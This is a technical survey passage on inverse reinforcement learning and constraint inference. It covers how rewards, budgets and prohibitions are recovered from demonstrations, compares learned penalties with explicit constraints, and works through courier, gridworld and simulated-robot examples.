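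Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an observer who has demonstrations from one environment and needs a policy for another, possibly with its own cost budget. They argue that picking any reward that fits the demonstrations is too optimistic, and that preparing for the worst possible one can be too cautious. They propose averaging the fitting rewards and planning with the average. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, the resulting policy has the smallest average loss over those rewards.

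The average needs a bounded set of rewards, and a common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that for optimal demonstrators this makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data, and they construct sets that avoid this bias. Their method gives a defensible decision, but it can't recover information that the demonstrations lack. An observer using it would predict the same behavior for the place agent and the button agent after the wires are swapped, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

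### Features that separate the reward from the cost

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour address this problem by restricting the class of rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the investment model discussed earlier. Proposition 4.14 gives a rank condition under which the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. It requires that no combination of features, apart from a constant, equals a shaping term plus a combination of the active costs.

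A computer can check this by writing the features as the columns of one matrix and the shaping terms and active costs as the columns of another. If no combination of features is constant, it is enough for the rank of the two matrices side by side to equal the sum of their separate ranks.

Suppose the courier passes two junctions every morning. At one, the shortcut past the school saves two minutes, and the employer allows it on at most 75 percent of mornings. At the other, a shortcut past a factory saves one minute and has no limit.

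- The condition holds if the courier cares only about minutes saved. The courier takes the factory shortcut on 73 percent of mornings, so a minute is worth 1, the school shortcut is worth 2, and the multiplier is 0.90.
- The condition fails if the courier may also have feelings about passing the school. That feature is identical to the constraint's cost, so its weight could be 0, 8 or any other number from −0.90 upwards.

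When the condition holds, the observer could also notice an overlooked limit. Without knowing about it, they would infer from the factory shortcut that a minute is worth 1 and from the school shortcut that it is worth 0.55, and no single weight explains both. With the additional feature, the same observer could explain the behavior perfectly by a dislike of passing the school worth 0.90, and would see no sign of the limit. Adding features to be safe therefore lets the observer represent more of what the courier might want, but also makes it easier to mistake a rule for a preference.

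### Lifting the budgets in a gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells with four actions, in which the agent slips 10 percent of the time. Two regions of the grid each had a budget of 0.02, so the demonstrator could spend very little time there. The learner searched for a reward in a class with either 20 or 36 features, and either accounted for the constraints or ignored them. The researchers then removed the budgets and measured how far the best policy for the learned reward fell short of optimal under the true reward.

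| Reward class | Loss with constraints modeled | Loss with constraints ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 20 features | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.29 |
| 36 features | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.59 |

The learner had the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, so none of these losses comes from a lack of data. The loss of 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is numerical error. The losses in the last column are what one would expect if the learner attributes the effect of the constraints to the reward. The demonstrator rarely enters the two regions, so the learner infers that they have low reward and continues to avoid them after the budgets are removed.

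With 36 features, the learner can give every cell its own reward. This breaks the rank condition, because the cost of being in a region is a combination of features. The small loss of 1.7 × 10⁻³ is therefore encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Other rewards in the class fit the same behavior, and an algorithm that returned one of them could have done much worse. When the learner ignored the constraints, the richer class did about twice as badly as the smaller one, even though it can reproduce the constrained behavior exactly with a penalty.

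### Learning from samples

In practice, an observer must estimate the occupancy measure from a limited number of recorded trajectories. A natural choice is then the reward under which the demonstrator appears to fall least short of the best permitted behavior. Theorem 5.1 bounds the suboptimality that results from sampling.

Suppose that sampling error changes the demonstrator's estimated return by at most e for every reward in the class. Under the true reward, the demonstrator's actual shortfall is zero, so its estimated shortfall is at most e. Under the learned reward, its estimated shortfall is also at most e, so its actual shortfall is at most 2e. Since e is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, halving this bound takes about four times as many demonstrations. A further gridworld test with sampled demonstrations supported the result.

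This guarantee applies to the demonstrator's own environment with the budgets in place, and a small sampling error can matter more in other environments or under other budgets. A courier who values the shortcut at 1 takes it on 73 percent of mornings, so the 75 percent limit is inactive. An observer who recognizes this can calculate the value exactly from the frequency, but one who mistakenly concludes that the limit is active can infer only that the value is at least 1.10. Distinguishing 73 percent from 75 percent at two standard errors would take about 2,000 mornings of observation.

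### Where the assumptions bind

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their results assume finite sets of states and actions, demonstrators who are optimal for their regularized objective, and an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the constraints.

Finiteness seems the least troubling of these, since occupancy measures also exist in continuous spaces. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) replaces the finite list of flow equations with an infinite-dimensional linear program. The EPFL thesis addresses unknown transition probabilities with its other algorithm, which updates the reward and the policy by stochastic gradient steps. It converged quickly and performed comparably to a method that is given the transition probabilities.

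Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the assumption of an optimal demonstrator with the assumption that the observer knows an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible policy. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss stays within its limit. They mention resource constraints as one possible reason for such a loss. For the courier, a limit of this kind would supply the missing upper bound on temptation. Ignoring entropy and their scaling of rewards, a courier who takes a valuable shortcut on 75 percent of mornings forgoes a quarter of its value. If the observer knows that this loss is at most 0.5 per morning, the shortcut can't be worth more than 2.

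Knowing the constraints includes knowing the exact budget. Suppose the employer's limit is 75 percent but the observer believes it is 80 percent. The observer will treat the limit as inactive and conclude that the shortcut is worth exactly 1.10, when 1.10 is only the lowest value it could have. If the observer believes the limit is 70 percent, the courier will appear to break it, and no reward will fit the courier's behavior. An observer can therefore detect a budget estimate that is too low, but may never notice one that is too high.

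## Recovering constraints from permitted behavior when the reward is known

An observer who knows the courier's reward can learn a prohibition from permitted behavior alone, by comparing how often the courier uses each road with how often the courier would use it if every road were open.

Sometimes the reward is known because the goal is obvious, such as reaching the customer as fast as possible. Otherwise, the observer can learn it from behavior recorded before the constraint existed. The learned reward may differ from the true one by potential shaping, but this doesn't change the behavior it predicts after a road closes, because the closure removes some actions without changing where the others lead.

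### How a closure raises the likelihood

Scobee and Sastry turned this comparison into a method for finding the most likely constraints. They use the trajectory model, in which the probability of a path depends on its total reward R:

P(path) = exp( R(path) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R/β) over all possible paths. An entropy-regularized demonstrator follows this formula when each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting.

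Now suppose a rule forbids some set C of states or actions. The paths that touch C drop out of the sum, so Z shrinks to a smaller number Z(C), and every remaining path becomes more likely by the factor Z/Z(C). If the forbidden paths had a total probability of m while they were open, then Z(C) = (1 − m)Z and the factor is 1/(1 − m). For N demonstrations that all avoid C,

likelihood with C / likelihood without C = ( 1 / (1 − m) )ᴺ

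If any demonstration violates the constraint C, the likelihood of the demonstrations under C is zero. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

### Tempting and untempting prohibitions

Two calculations at β = 1 show how much the result depends on what the rule forbids. In the first, the courier has a route worth −4 and a shortcut worth −2. If the shortcut were open, the courier would take it on 88 percent of trips, and ten trips without it would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Forbidding the shortcut makes each of these trips 8.4 times as likely, and all ten together 1.7 billion times as likely.

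In the second case, the alternative to the route worth −4 is a detour worth −10. The courier would take an open detour on only 0.25 percent of trips, so the probability of ten trips without it is 0.98. Forbidding the detour makes those ten trips only 1.025 times as likely, so they are almost no evidence that it is closed. If the observer initially thinks one road in a hundred is closed, the ten trips raise the probability that the detour is closed from 1 percent to 1.02 percent. The same observer would put the odds at about 17 million to one in favor of the shortcut being closed.

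In practice, permitted behavior reveals a prohibition only if it rules out something the demonstrator would otherwise do often. The observer would have to watch about 1,200 trips before the chance of never seeing the demonstrator take an open detour fell to 5 percent.

Failing to learn that an unappealing action is forbidden is mostly harmless as long as the task stays the same. A delivery robot that learns only that the shortcut is forbidden will rarely take the detour, for the same reason that the courier would rarely take it even if it were allowed. But if roadworks block the route worth −4, the robot will take the forbidden detour every time.

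An observer who can assign tasks can choose ones that make a prohibited action attractive. If the courier started from a depot at the other end of town, the detour might be worth −1 and its best alternative −3, so the courier would take the detour on 88 percent of trips if it were open. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this choice of tasks for continuous environments. Its algorithm repeatedly chooses start and goal states to elicit demonstrations that reduce uncertainty about the constraints. To find these states, it samples possible constraint maps from a statistical model fitted to the demonstrations so far.

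### Choosing among the sets that fit

Maximizing the likelihood is flawed because every added constraint that no demonstration violates raises the likelihood at least slightly. If any combination of states and actions can be a constraint, the most likely explanation is always that everything the demonstrator didn't do was forbidden.

The usual remedy is to look for the smallest constraint set that best explains the demonstrations, which is how Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) describe the goal of the field in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This convention works like a prior belief that prohibitions are rare. In cases such as the detour, where the data provide almost no evidence either way, this means assuming that the road is open.

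Scobee and Sastry follow the convention by adding one constraint at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action wherever it occurs, or a single feature, such as a type of terrain. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Predict the demonstrator's behavior under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of predicted paths that touch it at least once.
3. Add the candidate with the largest share, skipping any that a demonstration touches.
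4. Stop when the best remaining candidate improves the fit too little.

Finding the best combination of constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is computationally hard. After i steps, the greedy approach is guaranteed to have chosen constraints that remove at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints would have removed. This fraction is 100 percent for one constraint, 75 percent for two, 70 percent for three, and never less than 63 percent. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the chosen constraints are the true ones.

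The stopping rule measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much the distribution of observed paths differs from the predicted one. Since the demonstrations never violate the new constraint, adding it reduces the divergence by exactly −log(1 − m), where m is the share of the remaining probability that the constraint removes. With Scobee and Sastry's experimental threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds a constraint only if m is more than 9.5 percent. In the courier's case, it would close the shortcut, which reduces the divergence by about 2.1, and then stop, because closing the detour would reduce it by only 0.0025.

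This rule doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. If a road would carry 5 percent of the traffic when open, the algorithm will never close it, even after 10,000 trips that avoid it, which would be overwhelming evidence for a closure. And if a courier makes a single trip and takes one of two equally good roads, the algorithm will close the other. A rule that also counted the trips would avoid both mistakes.

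In experiments on a 9-by-9 grid with eight directions of movement, simulated agents walked from one corner to another under several constraints. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found constraints of all three kinds (a feature, an action and states). It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which agents would hardly ever have done anyway because the goal lay to the right. False constraints became more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted paths fitted the data very well, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

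Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the walkers' reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three free ones. The missed squares are another case of untempting prohibitions, because once the algorithm had marked some of the obstacle's squares, few predicted paths crossed the rest.

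### When actions have random outcomes

The trajectory model can favor bad gambles, such as the earlier example of a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time. A demonstrator who dislikes disasters would avoid the shortcut even without a rule against it, but an observer using the trajectory model would expect to see the shortcut often and would take its absence as evidence of a rule.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace the trajectory model with the causal-entropy model. A constraint now removes actions from the sum that defines the soft value, so the value of a state falls from V to some lower V_C. At β = 1, the quantity that takes the place of 1 − m is

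F(s) = exp( V_C(s) − V(s) )

The most likely constraint is the one with the lowest F at the starting state. When outcomes are deterministic, F is, as before, the probability that the unconstrained demonstrator satisfies the constraint. When outcomes are random, imposing the constraint raises a demonstration's log-likelihood by −log F only on average, because the gain also depends on which outcomes occurred.

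Calculating F doesn't require solving the whole problem again for each candidate. Starting from F = 1 at the final step and working backwards, the observer can use

F(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp( E[log F(s′)] )

where π is the policy without the new constraint and the sum runs over the actions that the constraint still permits. The algorithm can therefore score all the candidates during the same backward pass that computes the soft values, and its running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as in the deterministic version.

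Random outcomes also make it unclear whether forbidding a state rules out actions that only sometimes lead to it, such as taking the earlier alley that leads into a closed street one time in a hundred. McPherson and colleagues permit an action only if its probability of leading to a forbidden state is at most ψ, a risk tolerance that the observer infers along with the state.

Lowering ψ forbids more behavior, which always raises the likelihood, so the algorithm chooses the lowest value consistent with the demonstrations. This is usually the largest risk the demonstrator took. The estimate can make the demonstrator look too cautious. If the courier accepts a risk of 1 percent and the next riskier road has a risk of 30 percent, the true limit could be anywhere between the two.

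Scobee and Sastry suggest a different treatment in an appendix, which assumes that someone has selected only demonstrations without violations. The record then omits the one alley trip in a hundred that ends in the closed street, and the observer should correct the predicted frequencies for this. Their treatment is right if the data include only successful trips, and the first is right if the data include every trip.

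McPherson and colleagues tested their method with 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random wrong direction. The first five constraints the algorithm added were correct, but the sixth was wrong. The remaining true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrators had visited, and the algorithm instead picked a spot on the edge of that area.

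### From grids to robots

A robot with continuous joint angles and speeds has infinitely many states, so an algorithm can't test them one at a time. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) train a neural network ζ(s,a) to estimate whether an action in a state is permitted, with 1 for permitted and 0 for forbidden. The product of the network's outputs along a path replaces the yes-or-no test of whether the path touches C.

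Training alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much reward as it can while mostly avoiding what the network currently forbids. The second updates the network by comparing that policy's paths with the demonstrations, raising ζ where the demonstrator goes and lowering it where only the policy goes. Over many rounds, this pushes the policy out of places that offer reward but that the demonstrator never visited.

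A flexible network could still forbid nearly everything that the demonstrator didn't do. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regularizer, which subtracts δ|1 − ζ| from the objective for every path in the demonstrations and in the policy's own samples. Forbidding a path now lowers the objective unless it improves the fit enough to offset this penalty. The analyst has to choose δ, which plays a similar role to the stopping threshold in the greedy algorithm.

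The experiments used two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Both earned reward for distance and could move more easily backwards, but a rule forbade them to go more than 3 units behind the origin. The method learned to obey the rule and matched the demonstrator's performance. An adapted imitation-learning method did equally well, while a simple classifier did much worse.

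The methods differed more clearly when their constraints were applied to new robots. Anwar and colleagues took the constraint each method had learned from the ant and applied it to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple rolling robot with a different task. Only the constraint from their own method let the new robots perform as well as a demonstrator. With the other two constraints, the robots broke no rules but earned less than robots that ignored the rules, because these constraints forbade too much. The imitation method had therefore reproduced the ant's behavior without finding the rule behind it.

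### How well the methods perform

Liu and colleagues compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway driving task built from recordings of German traffic. GACL, the imitation method from the previous test, turns the constraint into a penalty in the reward. BC2L trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from other paths. MECL is the method of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL, which Liu and colleagues proposed, learns a probability distribution over constraints and makes the policy obey all the constraints sampled from it. The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true constraint.

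| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, minimum distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best on every task, and on the pendulum even the best one broke the constraint in 39 percent of runs. A low violation rate can also be misleading. GACL had the fewest violations on the highway, but it often drove off the road, which is partly why its average rewards were −19 and −17, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL.

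Liu and colleagues used a 7-by-7 grid, where they could compare the learned constraints directly with the true ones. Most methods produced policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but the constraint sets they learned were very different from the true ones and usually larger. MECL and VICRL penalize large constraint sets, but the penalties had little effect. A good match in behavior is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right constraints.

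Some demonstrations in a real dataset will violate the constraints. The greedy algorithm fails on such data because it discards a true constraint after a single violation. The neural network methods got gradually worse as violations became more common. MECL was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply once 80 percent of the demonstrations contained violations.

These tests favor constraint inference in one respect. Liu and colleagues used experiments to choose the constraints, selecting ones that an agent unaware of them would tend to break. The researchers even imposed the highway limits on simulated drivers themselves, since nobody knows exactly which rules the recorded drivers were following. The violation rates in the table are therefore little evidence of how many rules the same methods would miss among those an unaware agent would rarely break.

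### States from which failure is inevitable

A prohibition may not be fully recoverable even when the reward gives the demonstrator a reason to violate it. A rule against hitting a tree permits the same policies as a rule against every state from which hitting the tree is inevitable. Control engineers call this larger set of states the backward reachable tube of the failure states. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealized version of constraint learning finds the tube, not the failure states.

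The idealized learner scores each state by the log of a ratio. The numerator is how often an entropy-regularized agent with the same reward and no constraint visits the state, and the denominator is how often the state occurs in the demonstrations. The unconstrained agent has a positive probability of visiting each state, while the demonstrator has a positive probability of visiting each state from which it can still avoid failure and never visits the others. The ratio is therefore infinite in exactly the states from which failure is inevitable, and the learner marks all of them as forbidden.

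This learner forbids everything the demonstrator never does, which is the trivial solution that the smallest-set convention was meant to avoid. With unlimited data from an entropy-regularized demonstrator, this solution is no longer absurd, because the demonstrator eventually visits everything it safely can. But the smallest-set convention doesn't always identify the true rule either. If a one-way alley is the only entrance to a closed street and leads nowhere else, forbidding the alley predicts the same behavior as forbidding the street, and the two sets are equally small.

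Which of these sets the observer learns matters for transfer, though not for predicting the same demonstrator in the same environment. The tube depends on what the demonstrator's vehicle can do. A car heading straight for a wall at 20 m/s needs 50 meters to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so every position closer than that at this speed belongs to the tube. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 25 meters. A constraint learned from the first car would forbid the second car from being 30 meters from the wall at this speed, although the second car could stop in time.

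Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle. They trained experts for an agile version of the car and for one with less than half the control over its speed and steering, using about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. The learned constraints resembled the tubes they calculated separately, and the constraint for the less agile car was larger. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which they suggest is why earlier work, which mostly used agile systems, gave the impression that constraint learning recovers the failure states.

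A constraint learned from a clumsy vehicle will therefore make an agile one too cautious. Transferring a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a clumsier one adds no excess caution, although Qadri and colleagues expect it there too. If the moderately agile vehicle can't avoid failure from some state, a vehicle with only some of the same controls can't either, so the clumsier vehicle would have to avoid all those states anyway.

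Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure states, so the overlap does too. The overlap contains nothing else if, from every other state, at least one vehicle could still avoid failure. Using several vehicles is similar to adding a second environment when learning rewards, which removed an ambiguity that no amount of data from the first environment could. They leave testing the proposal to future work.

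### Better paths as negative examples

Learning what is forbidden would be easier with examples of violations. Some methods obtain them by letting a robot explore, which can be dangerous, and others use existing recordings that may include violations. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate synthetic substitutes from safe demonstrations alone.

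A method by Zhang and colleagues first learns a model of how the robot moves. It then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random changes to the robot's actions, and uses the model to predict the result. If the altered version has a higher total reward than the original, including the expected reward after those steps, the method labels it as a violation, because an optimal demonstrator would have taken the better path if it had been allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that this labeling is correct if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions of movement and future reward are exact.

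In practice the predictions are approximate, but 92 to 100 percent of the altered paths the method selected contained a violation, depending on the task.

The method also uses the demonstrations. If a demonstrator could have gained reward by moving slightly further in some direction but didn't, a constraint must oppose that move. The reward and the constraint balance there, as they do for the courier at the 75 percent limit. Both the altered paths and this balance condition were necessary. With the altered paths alone, the learned constraint rejected every test transition, which is the trivial solution again, although the true constraints permitted between 26 and 77 percent of them. With the balance condition alone, it was too permissive in four of five tasks. With both, the share of transitions it permitted was within 12 percentage points of the true share on average.

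Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs recordings of possibly unsafe behavior. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. In five robot tasks, policies trained with the constraints their method learned had 34.6 to 96.8 percent fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE's. The largest improvement was for an ant robot with a speed limit, which broke the limit on 2.8 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE, although ICSDICE's results on this task varied widely between runs.

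When the observer already knows the form of the constraint, a related method needs far less data. From a single demonstration, it estimated the half-cheetah's boundary at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For the ant, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this larger error to a demonstration that was further from optimal.

The method assumes that demonstrators are optimal, but entropy-regularized demonstrators by design sometimes choose worse options. Suppose a courier takes a road worth 0 on 12 percent of mornings, even though a road worth 2 is open beside it. On each of those mornings, the method would wrongly label the better road a violation. Like the likelihood approach, the method also misses prohibitions that don't lower the demonstrator's reward, because they leave no better path to use as a negative example.

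All these methods depend on the reward being right, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values. Violations rose in all five tasks, by a factor of about 2 to 6. A second network, trained to match the slope of the reward as well as its values, did better in every task. This method therefore requires both accurate reward values and an accurate slope, which gives the direction in which the demonstrator would have preferred to move.

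## Learning a penalty in place of a constraint

Suppose an observer knows that the courier values the shortcut at 2 and sees the courier take it on 75 percent of mornings. A penalty of 0.90 per trip explains why the courier doesn't take it more often. The observer can find this penalty with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by holding the known reward fixed and solving for the penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is enough and that methods that model constraints explicitly are needlessly complicated. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that a penalty learned in one environment can lead to unsafe behavior in another.

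### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

Many methods of constraint inference solve a problem with three nested searches, over a cost c, a multiplier ξ and a policy π:

max over c, max over ξ ≥ 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − ξc) − J(π, r − ξc)

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy and J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π. The innermost search finds the policy that earns the most under the penalized reward r − ξc, and the expression compares the demonstrator with that policy. Its minimum is never positive, because the search could always return π_E. The two outer searches look for the cost and multiplier that bring this minimum closest to zero, the value at which the demonstrator looks optimal.

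The budget b does not appear. In the Lagrangian, it adds the same amount, ξb, to every policy's score, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another.

The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product ξc. Doubling the cost and halving the multiplier leaves this product unchanged, so even the three-level method can't determine either one separately. Hugessen and colleagues use this in Theorem 4.1. Suppose the class of possible costs is closed under positive scaling, so that if it contains c, it also contains ξc for every ξ ≥ 0. Then a search over costs with the multiplier fixed at 1 already covers every product ξc, so the search over multipliers is redundant. Removing it leaves a two-level problem with the same optimal value, which is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known.

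For the courier, a three-level method might return a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 0.90, or a cost of 2 and a multiplier of 0.45. The two-level method returns a cost of 0.90.

The condition on the class matters in practice. The neural network that Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) train to recognize permitted actions outputs a number between 0 and 1, so it can't represent a cost above 1, and their method needs a separate multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues instead let the network output any positive number. This gives up the known bounds on how fast the three-level method learns, which require a bounded class of costs, but Hugessen and colleagues point out that those bounds rarely apply to large neural networks anyway.

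### Tests on simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on the five simulated robots from the benchmark in the previous section, with five random seeds for each. They compared it mainly with MECL, which adjusts an explicit multiplier. They measured how often an episode violated the constraint and how much reward the robot collected before its first violation.

The experiments used a basic version of the method, which clips the learned cost to a fixed range, and an improved version, which replaces the clipping with a regularizer that pushes the cost toward zero wherever the demonstrator goes. The improved version also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of a network so that it can keep adapting as the learned cost changes.

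Averaged over the five robots, the basic version broke the constraint less often than MECL, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. The improved version also collected significantly more reward on all four. The regularizer accounted for most of the gain over the basic version.

Results for individual robots varied widely between seeds. On three of the five robots, at least one version of the method clearly collected more reward than MECL with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. This comparison favors the new method because it had five versions, counting the partial combinations, and only one had to beat MECL.

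Earlier tests had suggested that methods with a multiplier work better when demonstrators sometimes violate the constraints. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, using datasets in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations contained a violation. Their improved method collected more reward than MECL in all three cases, though the difference was significant only at 20 percent. Both had almost no violations. GACL, the older imitation method, collected no reward before its first violation in any of the three cases. The advantage previously credited to the multiplier may therefore have come from other details of the algorithms.

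The same doubt applies to the new method's advantage, because it trained its policies with SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, while MECL used PPO, which learns only from recent attempts. Hugessen and colleagues built a version of the three-level method with SAC to remove this difference, but it performed poorly with all six combinations of learning rates they tried, so the comparison remained confounded. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning can compete with the three-level method, but say they can't conclude that it is always better.

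All these tests took place in the environment where the robots had learned the penalty, so they don't show whether it would work elsewhere.

### A penalty that is only just large enough

In their survey of constraint inference, Liu and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong after transfer. An agent can reach its goal by a short path worth 10, which passes through a forbidden state, or by a longer path worth 9. The demonstrator always takes the longer path. An observer could infer that the state is forbidden, or that entering it carries a penalty slightly above 1.

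Suppose the observer learns a penalty of 1.5 for the forbidden state. The short path is then worth 8.5, and an optimal agent takes the longer one, as the demonstrator did. In a new environment where the longer path is worth only 8, the short path is still worth 8.5, so the agent goes through the forbidden state. An agent that treats the state as forbidden takes the longer path in both environments.

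A penalty of 100 would have fitted the demonstrations equally well and worked in both environments. For an optimal demonstrator, the data give only a lower limit on the penalty, and the observer cannot learn from them how far above it to go. Choosing a huge penalty to be safe works if the true rule is a hard constraint, but if the rule is a budget, it makes the agent give up everything the budget allowed.

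### What an explicit constraint guarantees

Yue and colleagues compare the two approaches in general. Their penalty learner searches for any correction to the known reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. Their constraint learner searches for a cost function under which the demonstrator's policy is the best one permitted. Both problems have many solutions, so Yue and colleagues ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole set to a given accuracy.

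Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. The penalty learner's bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, and the constraint learner's with 1/(1 − γ)⁶. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 400 at γ = 0.95. It arises because the constraint learner must work out which unused actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, since those must have a cost. This is especially hard when some actions would have earned only slightly more or less than the demonstrator's.

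These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a constraint learner needs more data. They also apply to different errors, one in costs and the other in reward corrections. But the penalty learner did converge faster in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

The constraint learner needs extra data but has a safety guarantee for hard constraints. If an action would earn more than the demonstrator's policy in both environments, the learned cost will also prevent that action in the new environment, whatever the rewards are there (Lemma 5.2). This is because any positive cost rules out an action under a hard constraint.

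The guarantee does not cover an action that becomes tempting only in the new environment, such as a forbidden detour that a delivery robot takes once roadworks block its usual route. The proof also assumes that the learned cost falls on the tempting action. If a town bars vans from an alley that leads only into one street, a learner may put the cost on the street instead. If the town later connects the alley to a different street, the learned constraint will not stop vans from using the alley, however tempting it is.

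A learned constraint can also be too strict. Qadri and colleagues showed that it may forbid states that were dangerous only for the demonstrator's own vehicle. They add that in a new system it may leave no permitted policy. A penalty would still let the agent act.

Theorem 5.3 shows that a penalty can fail in a new environment if the change raises the value of the forbidden action, relative to the alternatives, by more than the margin by which the penalty made it worse than the demonstrator's action in the original environment. In a worked example, an agent can reach a goal worth 10 directly through a forbidden cell or by going around it. With γ = 0.7, a penalty of 3 reduces the value of the direct route to 1.9, compared with 2.4 for going around. When the goal is worth 20 and some moves have random outcomes, the direct route is worth 6.8 with the same penalty, compared with 4.0 for going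 around.

The experiments follow the same pattern. In four gridworlds, Yue and colleagues trained both learners with a goal worth 1, then raised the goal's value to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 percent. The learned penalties produced policies that entered forbidden cells, while the learned costs kept the agent out of them and its reward approached that of an expert trained in the new environment. In another test, they replaced the hard constraint with a small budget and changed only the goal's value. The penalty remained safe up to a value of 1.4 and failed at 1.6 and above, while the learned cost remained safe up to 2, the highest value they tried.

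These tests are severe for a fixed penalty, because a penalty that just outweighs a goal worth 1 is unlikely to outweigh a goal worth 15. The change was milder on the half-cheetah, where they increased the rewards by 10 percent and added noise to the robot's observations. The penalty again failed to keep the robot safe, and the learned cost did better. This test used three seeds and the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, not the improved one.

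### When the demonstrator is entropy-regularized

The results on sample size and safety are for a demonstrator that maximizes reward exactly, with no entropy bonus. The sample bounds do not apply to an entropy-regularized demonstrator, because they describe sets of solutions that depend on exact optimality.

The safety guarantee is broader when the demonstrator is entropy-regularized. An observer who knew the demonstrator's exact policy could identify every action that the demonstrator rules out, tempting or not, although the problem of the alley and the street remains. With a limited record, the observer can again detect only the ruled-out actions that are tempting.

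The problem with the barely sufficient penalty changes form when the demonstrator is entropy-regularized. In Liu and colleagues' example with β = 1, such a demonstrator would take the short path on 38 percent of trips if the penalty were 1.5. An observer who never saw this in 20 trips could almost rule out a penalty that small. After 50 trips without seeing it, the observer could reject any penalty below about 3.8 at the 5 percent level. But an entropy-regularized agent with a penalty of 3.8 would still take the forbidden path on about 14 percent of trips in the new environment. More data would support a larger penalty, which would make such trips rarer but never impossible.

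Budgets cause a different problem, because Yue and colleagues' theory of budget constraints assumes a demonstrator who never randomizes. That excludes a courier who takes the shortcut on 75 percent of mornings. If the shortcut is known to be worth 2, this courier's behavior fixes the penalty at 0.90. The next table shows what happens if the shortcut's value then changes.

| New value of the shortcut | Mornings with the 75% limit | Mornings with the penalty of 0.90 |
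|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 89% |

The fixed penalty is too strict when the shortcut is worth less and too weak when it is worth more. The correct multiplier is 0 when the shortcut is worth 1 and 1.90 when it is worth 3. Observing the courier under both values would therefore help distinguish a limit from a penalty.

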